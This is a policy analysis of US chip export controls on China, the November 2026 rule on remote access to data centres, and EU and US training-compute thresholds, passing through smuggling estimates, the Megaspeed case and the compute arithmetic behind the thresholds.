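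Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Three unnamed people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Beijing then restricted the imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

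### How much compute China has

Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, also from Epoch AI, reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling.

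Chinese factories make far too few AI chips to replace those that US controls block. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The percentage falls because Nvidia is growing and because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing speed from each gigabyte, giving it about a hundred times Huawei's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

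Still, Huawei can build large data centres with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, that many H100s would draw about 105 megawatts. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than it can supply the chips.

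Forecasts of the compute gap between the United States and China depend on both American policy and Chinese production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (Goujon and Reynolds, December 2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In its "transactional" scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the United States ends H200 sales to China and acts against smuggling and unapproved remote access.

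| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2030 the US lead over China is fivefold both under strict controls with fast Chinese chip production and under looser policy with slow production. If strict controls cause Chinese production to grow fast, the United States would end up no further ahead than if it had kept selling chips to China.

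### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese AI compute, which implies a total equivalent to roughly two million H100s. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about 30 per cent to that total if Beijing let them in.

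Customs records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If all of them were H100s, that would be over a million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range but well above its median.

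Prosecutors have dealt with only a fraction of this smuggling. Since January 2025, US authorities have charged 17 people with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* covers charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, they would hold about 7,300 chips, around 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

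The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, an AI infrastructure company in Singapore. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the joint statement, issued in November 2026, announced no charges against Megaspeed.

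Megaspeed denies smuggling. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company stands by its December 2025 statement that there was "no evidence" of any violation and that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had confirmed this. Nvidia has also said that the claims were investigated and debunked. The US Justice Department nonetheless took over the case after the June inspection. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore has been running a separate investigation since February 2025 into suspected false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed has since promised to cooperate with the American authorities and audit its inventory.

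The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and had left Megaspeed in August 2025. Press reports alleged that she had passed information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegation a groundless smear. Jensen Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that information from the US government had convinced the board that he posed no national security risk.

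Press reports summarised by Rhodium Group allege that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed for months before putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November. If the reports are accurate, the small number of chip suppliers has a drawback for the regulator, because a company that sells most of the world's AI chips has unusual influence over the officials who depend on it.

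### Whether efficient Chinese models show that the controls failed

Critics say that if the controls were meant to keep China from building highly capable models, they have failed. Chinese developers trail American ones by only a few months, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with perhaps an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Critics also say that the controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter rules would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance, and that the United States would do better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and that developers are beginning to use them for training.

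Defenders of the controls reply that China could match the best American models without matching the American AI industry. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would draw level that year and argued that the American advantage in total compute would matter more. Chinese models did not quite draw level, but the argument about compute doesn't depend on that prediction. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one. With more chips, a country can run more experiments at once and serve more users, even if its rival's best model is nearly as good. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, that many chips would more than double what China had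 at the end of 2025.

Defenders of the controls are right that limits on chips can be effective even if Chinese models lag only slightly behind American ones. DeepSeek is also weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because Nvidia could sell H800s to China without a licence until BIS changed the rule in 2023. But some of the gap would exist without any controls because Chinese companies also have less money, so the size of the gap does not show how much of it the controls caused. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

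Smuggling is good evidence that the controls have an effect, because buyers would not pay middlemen and risk prosecution for hundreds of thousands of chips if they could get enough of them legally. It also shows that many chips still get past the controls.

The claim about domestic chipmaking is harder to test. China had been building up its chip industry for years before the AI boom. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held back most of the chips, which suggests it would now limit its dependence on Nvidia whatever the United States did. Critics can answer that it does so because of four years of restrictions. Either way, a protected market gives Huawei customers but not memory chips or advanced manufacturing equipment, and controls on those are the main limit on its output. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against a ban on finished chips alone than against one combined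 with controls on memory and manufacturing equipment.

### What the growth of inference changes

As companies use more of their compute to run models, the limit on the number of chips matters more. A Chinese developer with a good model and too few chips has to ration access, charge more or give each question less computing time. Parrack argues that the American advantage in chips will become more valuable as models do more of the work of researchers and other employees. On that view, a country with a ninth as many chips can run about a ninth as many AI workers of a given quality. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls want the United States to act before AI systems start to build their own successors, while Jensen Huang regards such automation as another ordinary step in AI development.

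Inference also makes chips below the line more useful, because separate users' questions can go to separate machines, including ones with Huawei chips. TPP is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a model. To produce each word fragment, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. If those weights take up 40 gigabytes, an H100 can produce at most 84 fragments a second for a single user and an H200 at most 120, although both have a TPP of 15,840. An H20 can produce up to 100, with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. Under the 2023 line, Nvidia could therefore sell China a chip that was weak for training but strong for inference. The January 2026 rule separately caps memory bandwidth, but the cap is high enough to allow the H200.

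Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centres abroad, which was largely legal until a BIS rule of November 2026.

### The three questions

Chip export controls apply when someone sells or ships a physical chip. They limit how much compute a country can accumulate, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has little control over how people use a chip once it has arrived.

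A tenfold fall in the compute needed for a capability would remove most of the protection that export controls give against it. Huawei's Horinger site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days, if its chips ran as efficiently as Sastry and colleagues assume for the H100. If the capability needed only 10^25 FLOP, the site would take about five days, and a smuggler could supply the 10,000 H100s needed to finish the run in 39 days. Those chips would be 1.5 per cent of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already brought in. The ratio of US to Chinese chip stocks would not change.

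The control depends on Nvidia and its resellers checking their customers, TSMC refusing some orders, and the governments of Malaysia and Singapore inspecting warehouses and customs declarations. It also depends on the US administration's willingness to enforce it, which was in doubt for much of 2025 and 2026. It does not require China's consent, although Beijing has lately kept out more H200s than Washington has. The control becomes less effective at restricting any fixed capability over time, but it continues to constrain the most advanced developers for as long as Chinese factories cannot supply the chips those developers lack.

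## Cloud customer checks and the November 2026 data centre rule

For years, a Chinese AI company that could not lawfully buy an Nvidia H100 could lawfully rent one in another country. Cloud customer checks, also called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, address this by requiring firms that rent out compute to identify their customers and those customers' owners. Some versions also require the firms to report large customers or turn them away. The checks work best when a customer needs so many chips that only a few companies could fill the order, and any of them would notice it. They work less well when a customer needs only fifty chips, because many more companies can supply that number.

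### Why renting a chip was not an export

American export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology across borders, and changes in who holds them or how they are used once they are abroad. When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia. The company sends data and instructions over the internet and receives the results, which may include the weights of a finished model. BIS decided in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity in this way, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

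Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes how data centre operators installed advanced chips in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East where American controls were looser, then sold access to customers in countries that could not import the chips. Ordinary rental was legal, although an operator could break the law by passing controlled technology to a customer online, and Americans sometimes needed a licence to provide support. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore rent thousands of H100s from a neighbouring data centre without a licence, even though it needed one to receive its own.

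Chinese companies used data centres in Thailand and Malaysia to train AI models, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that served Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department neither enforced nor replaced the AI Diffusion Rule. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that Chinese firms could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which it says would add about 60 per cent to China's compute in 2026. That percentage implies China otherwise has about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's figures, which include smuggled chips, imply roughly two million, so the addition would be about a third. Renting would have given Chinese companies as much compute as all the smuggling in Epoch AI's median estimate.

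### The 2024 proposal and the Remote Access Security Act

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their ultimate owners. They would also have had to report any foreign customer whose purchase could be used to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out that this reporting would be difficult because a cloud company cannot tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and the developer may not know either.

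The Commerce Department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 executive order on which the proposal's AI reporting duty was based. In June 2026, members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar were proposing a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies choose whether to report suspected misuse to the department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

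The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the Trump administration instead attached many of the customer checks planned under the AI Diffusion Rule to particular deals and licences, including those for the Middle East and for H200 sales to China. Operators that did not need a licence did not have to meet these conditions.

A more direct remedy is to change the law. The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities the Commerce Department may control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, where the department finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill itself does not ban any rental or name any country. BIS would have to write any such restrictions, and it would have to inform congressional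 committees but would not need their approval.

The *Remote Access Security Act* has been referred to the Senate Banking Committee but has not had a Senate vote, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill. In July Freshfields said it had a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

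The Senate and House versions also differ in which cloud services they cover. The Senate version covers only infrastructure services, in which a customer rents bare computing power and runs its own software. IAPS wants the Senate to add platform services, in which the cloud company manages the system, because a developer could train the same model there. The House definition appears wide enough to cover finished software used online, which would let BIS control access to American AI models as well as to chips.

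### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before the Senate did. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Under the rule, whether a chip can lawfully be supplied depends on who will use it remotely. The rule does not classify renting out a chip as an export.

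A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" compute at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' scores on the US measure of computing capacity. Officials review applications case by case. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

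The rule counts data centres as one if they form a network that shares resources, balances workloads and replicates data as a unified whole. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a large cluster among connected buildings. An operator that imports chips for a permitted customer also needs a separate licence to rent them to a Chinese customer later, because the rule treats that change of use as a transfer. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

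Suppose an operator in Malaysia owns 5,000 H100s and rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. At 15,840 TPP each, the rented chips total 31.7 million TPP, well above the threshold. Since the service began before the rule, the operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If it cut the Chinese contract to 700 chips, the total would fall to 11.1 million TPP and the service could continue without a licence. The threat works because most operators will want Nvidia's next generation of chips. It would matter less to an operator content with its existing chips.

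Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security.

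Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. This applies whoever rents the chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without this licence but still needs a licence to rent out more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer. BIS also says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

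The rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have covered American cloud companies at home, and the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to do so.

### How much a developer can do with 758 chips

Nvidia's H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840, so about 758 of them reach the 12,000,000 threshold. The newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so about 333 are enough. At the prices and power use that Sastry and colleagues assume, 758 H100s would cost around $37 million a year to rent and draw about one megawatt. Outside researchers can readily spot data centres that draw about 100 megawatts.

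TPP measures speed, so the size of the training run that fits below the line depends on how long the customer keeps the chips. If each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak of 990 trillion operations per second, the cluster performs

758 × 0.4 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

That comes to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. Both totals would be a quarter lower at the 30 per cent that Sastry and colleagues assume.

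This is enough to train a good model. In a little over seven months, the cluster could perform the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. The 758 chips could have supported the project's largest single training run but not the whole project, because Moonshot also needed compute for experiments and unsuccessful runs.

The line will also let through more capability each year unless BIS lowers it. If efficiency triples annually, the same chips will match training runs of the following sizes by the methods of November 2026:

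| Years after the rule | 90 days on 758 H100s | One year on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 | 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

After three years, a customer just below the threshold could do what takes more than 20,000 H100s today. If efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year instead, the figure would be about 12,000. Distillation could raise either figure.

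Nobody is going to overtake the leading companies with a single cluster of 758 H100s. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take that cluster 53 years.

The threshold is a less precise limit on running models than on training them, because it counts an H200 the same as an H100 even though the H200 has faster memory, which matters more for running models.

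### Ways around the line

A developer could rent from several operators at once. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, each would supply 11.1 million TPP and see only its own contract. Together the 7,000 chips could perform 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. Splitting work this way is easy when it divides into independent pieces, such as answering different users' questions or running small experiments. The five-country licence makes this kind of renting harder in Southeast Asia, because an operator there that isn't American needs permission for new chips however few it rents to Chinese companies, and BIS can attach customer checks to that permission. Operators elsewhere, or with enough chips already, don't face this requirement.

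One large training run is much harder to divide. Ball argued in 2024 that any compute threshold for customer checks would show evaders how to avoid it, by splitting the run into chunks small enough to stay under the limit at each facility. In this technique, called decentralised training, chips at different sites repeatedly adjust a shared set of weights, so the sites have to keep exchanging their changes. For a model with a trillion weights stored in two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the sites exchanged everything after each training step, the chips would spend much of their time waiting. Developers can reduce the delay by letting each site train alone for many steps before sharing its changes, or by compressing them.

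Ball acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work across different companies' data centres or different types of chip, and thought the exact evasion he described might never be possible. He still expected progress, because almost everyone in AI would benefit. Large companies want to combine sites that cannot get enough electricity on their own, universities want to pool small clusters, and Chinese developers face export controls. The rule's provision on linked data centres covers an operator that links its own sites. It is less clear what the provision can do when a customer links sites whose owners have no contact with each other, since neither owner would know that the total was above the threshold.

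Hidden ownership is an older problem and probably a more common one. A Chinese developer could rent through a company in Singapore whose shareholders are other companies. The rule covers compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so the arrangement is unlawful if the operator knows about it, but the operator has to discover it first. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm writing about a different BIS rule that requires similar tracing, warned that no commercial screening tool could add up ownership stakes across the government's lists, and that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions might forbid a company to collect the information. A start-up that really has moved its headquarters out of China and has no Chinese parent may not meet the headquarters test, even if most of its engineers stayed behind.

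The exemption for recommender systems creates another loophole. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develop advanced AI models, and the same chips can do either job. An operator can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but must often rely on the customer's account of what the chips are computing.

Some users can get computing power without renting or buying from an American company. A data centre could offer Huawei chips, although Huawei makes too few to replace Nvidia's, and China needs most of them at home. The November rule also makes it harder for chip designers in the countries that need a licence to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, but it cannot affect chips that Chinese companies already own. Even the lower estimate of China's stock, 1.1 million H100s, is more than a thousand times what the threshold allows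 at one site.

The line is irrelevant to harm by individuals and small groups, because someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home is not a cloud customer.

### What an operator's records are good for

These methods of evasion are much less useful to a company that wants compute on the scale of China's largest developers. To keep 670,000 rented H100s below the threshold, Chinese firms would have to spread them over nearly 900 unlinked sites. That would duplicate staff, slow training and make it more likely that one of the operators reported them. The rule can therefore reduce the total amount of rented compute even if it fails to stop any particular model.

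Rental also leaves the owner in control of the chips. An operator in Malaysia can close a customer's account the same day, whereas American officials have no practical way to switch off a smuggled chip once it reaches Shenzhen. Because operators bill by the hour, they also record who paid, how many chips they used and when. If investigators later learn that a company was training models for an army or hiding its owners, these records can show which other data centres and middlemen it used. The records are useful whatever training currently costs, provided that someone checked the customer's identity at the start.

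The 2024 proposal was better suited to this purpose than the 2026 rule is. Its identity checks would have applied to foreign customers generally, and only the reports on AI training had a size test. Better algorithms would have made those reports less complete but would not have affected the identity checks. The new rule requires a licence starting at 12 million TPP, and operators have to look into smaller customers' ownership only far enough to know whether they count towards the total. The drawback of the older approach is that cloud companies would have to verify many foreign customers who rent a few chips for ordinary business.

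An operator may be unable to tell from its records whether a customer that used 600 chips for a month was a drug company screening molecules or a developer training a model. BIS will also receive monthly reports from American companies on chips bound for the five diversion-risk countries. These should help it notice when deliveries are out of proportion to the data centres there.

### How industry and experts responded

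Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and sponsored the cloud bill, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would. The estimate of rented computing power equivalent to 670,000 H100s supports her judgement, if it is even roughly right. Nvidia, which had strongly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, declined to comment, according to AsiaOne.

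The way the government issued the rule attracted almost as much attention as its content. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department published the 132-page rule without prior notice or consultation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed the text to the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

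The disagreement behind that attribution could affect how the rule works, because BIS decides the licence applications. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over chip diversion, and that Commerce had not done so. Case-by-case review leaves officials free to approve most applications or almost none. If they approve the large American cloud companies' requests to serve Chinese customers, the result will be closer to Rhodium Group's "transactional" scenario than to its strict one.

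Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises the industry, identifies the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main subjects for public comment. It suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also calls BIS's assertion in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may now have to worry about past contracts as well as current ones.

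### What happens when training becomes ten times cheaper

The rule applies to the contract between a data centre and its customer, but BIS's leverage comes from the supply of chips. BIS can make demands of a company in Bangkok because that company wants to buy from Nvidia and has no comparable alternative. If Huawei or another maker outside American control could fill the order, the company could ignore those demands.

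Training a model with a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP would occupy 758 H100s for almost 13 months. If the compute required fell tenfold, training would take 39 days, and a developer could train several such models a year without anyone needing a licence. To restrict the same capability, BIS would have to lower the threshold to about 76 chips, which would cover many more operators and customers with no connection to advanced AI. A developer that needs 100,000 chips to compete with the leading companies would remain far above either threshold. The licence requirement therefore becomes less effective at restricting any fixed level of capability but still covers the most advanced developers. Records of customers' identities remain useful to investigators even after the capability has spread.

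The operators' cooperation matters most, and there are many more operators than makers of advanced chips. They have to investigate who owns the customers that pay them well, and the governments of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have to tolerate American rules for businesses on their territory. The threat of trade penalties may secure that tolerance for now, but it also gives those governments a reason to look for other suppliers.

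## Training-compute thresholds in Europe and the United States

The rules on chips and cloud rental limit how much computing power a developer can get. A training-compute threshold lets developers train what they like, but gives them extra legal duties once a model's training uses more than a set number of operations. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and California and New York later chose 10^26. Legislators in all three places assumed that the amount of training shows which models deserve attention. That assumption was fairly safe at the time but has become less so.

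### How the European presumption works

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as language models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Their providers must keep technical documentation that includes training compute, although developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the Act presumes that it has such capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP.

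The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. An open-source licence does not exempt the provider from any of these duties. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

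A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the duties still apply. Before training, the provider has no model to test, so it can do little more than compare its plans with existing models.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It considers factors such as the model's test scores and number of users. After six months, the model's provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. An explanatory recital at the start of the EU AI Act says the figure should change as algorithms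 and hardware improve.

### What goes into the total

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised the Commission on how to count. They wrote the study as outside experts for its Joint Research Centre (JRC), and their recommendations do not bind it. One method starts from the design of the model:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute is roughly C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

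The other method starts from the hardware, like the earlier calculation for 758 H100s. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would have needed about 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations at the same 40 per cent of peak speed.

Deciding which computations belong in the total is harder. The Act's recital includes activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as generating synthetic data, which is training material written by other models. Erben and colleagues would count whatever directly changes the final model's weights and leave out abandoned experiments. By that principle they would also leave out generating synthetic data, because a developer can reuse the data for many models and an auditor may not be able to tell who or what wrote a text. They concede that the recital suggests counting it.

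Combined models are another problem. If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10^25 FLOP, the total could be counted as 10^26, or as 10^25 because the parts' abilities overlap. Erben and colleagues suggest using the largest part's figure. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, but say they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

### How many models are above the line

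In its latest published count, from June 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It could not rule out another 22. Few developers disclose their training compute, so the list depends heavily on inference from test scores, costs and hardware. Epoch AI calls nine of the 33 estimates high-precision and ten speculative.

The number has almost certainly grown since then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At that staffing level, the upper end of the forecast would mean eight or nine models per staff member.

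The Commission has discussed raising the threshold for more than a year. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026 and lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026, four months before enforcement began, the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

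### Why equal amounts of compute don't mean equal ability

*Three challenges facing compute-based AI policies* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, describes three flaws in how laws count FLOP.

Some uses of compute improve a model far more than others. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Developers have since added reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on the science test GPQA Diamond and 50 per cent on hard mathematics problems, while its reasoning model o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but this is a best guess because OpenAI has not confirmed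 that it built o1 on GPT-4o. The version of o1 in the comparison also spent more time on each answer, so training does not explain the whole gain.

Evidence from DeepSeek is clearer because the company published more about its methods. Its R1-Zero model scored 10 per cent on a mathematics competition before reasoning training and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps of it. That training took about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the underlying model. OpenAI's GPT-5 is better than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI (2025) found that it took less compute to train. Developers were increasing reasoning training tenfold every three to five months in 2025. The European total includes reasoning training, so very heavy use of it will push a model towards the threshold, but the threshold gives every operation the same weight, whether it is used for pre-training or reasoning training.

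The total can also leave out compute that made a model better. When a developer distils a model, much of the student's ability comes from the training of its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the operations a teacher performs for the student, but not those that went into training the teacher. Suppose a student with 30 billion active weights learns from 20 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 100 billion active weights processes the same tokens to guide it:

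- Training the student: 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- Running the teacher: 2 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 7.6 × 10^24, below the European threshold even if the teacher took 5 × 10^25 to train. Reward models, which grade another model's answers during training, cause a similar problem. A developer may use a lot of compute to build a good one, and most rules don't clearly count it.

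The third defect is that a model can become more capable after training ends. Its user can give it web search, a place to run code or more time to think, as in Ord's example of a model that stays below 10^25 FLOP but performs as if it were far above. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026) summarises a newer case from the *State of AI Report 2026*. The open-weight model GLM-5.1 solved 52.5 per cent of a set of 100 programming problems, and 65.5 per cent with different tools, context and feedback. Its weights were the same both times, so the improvement added nothing to its training compute.

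### Too many ordinary models and too few cheap ones

These defects can cause a threshold to fail in two ways. It can burden models that are no longer remarkable, and it can miss models that are capable but were cheap to train. Epoch AI's estimates show both happening:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
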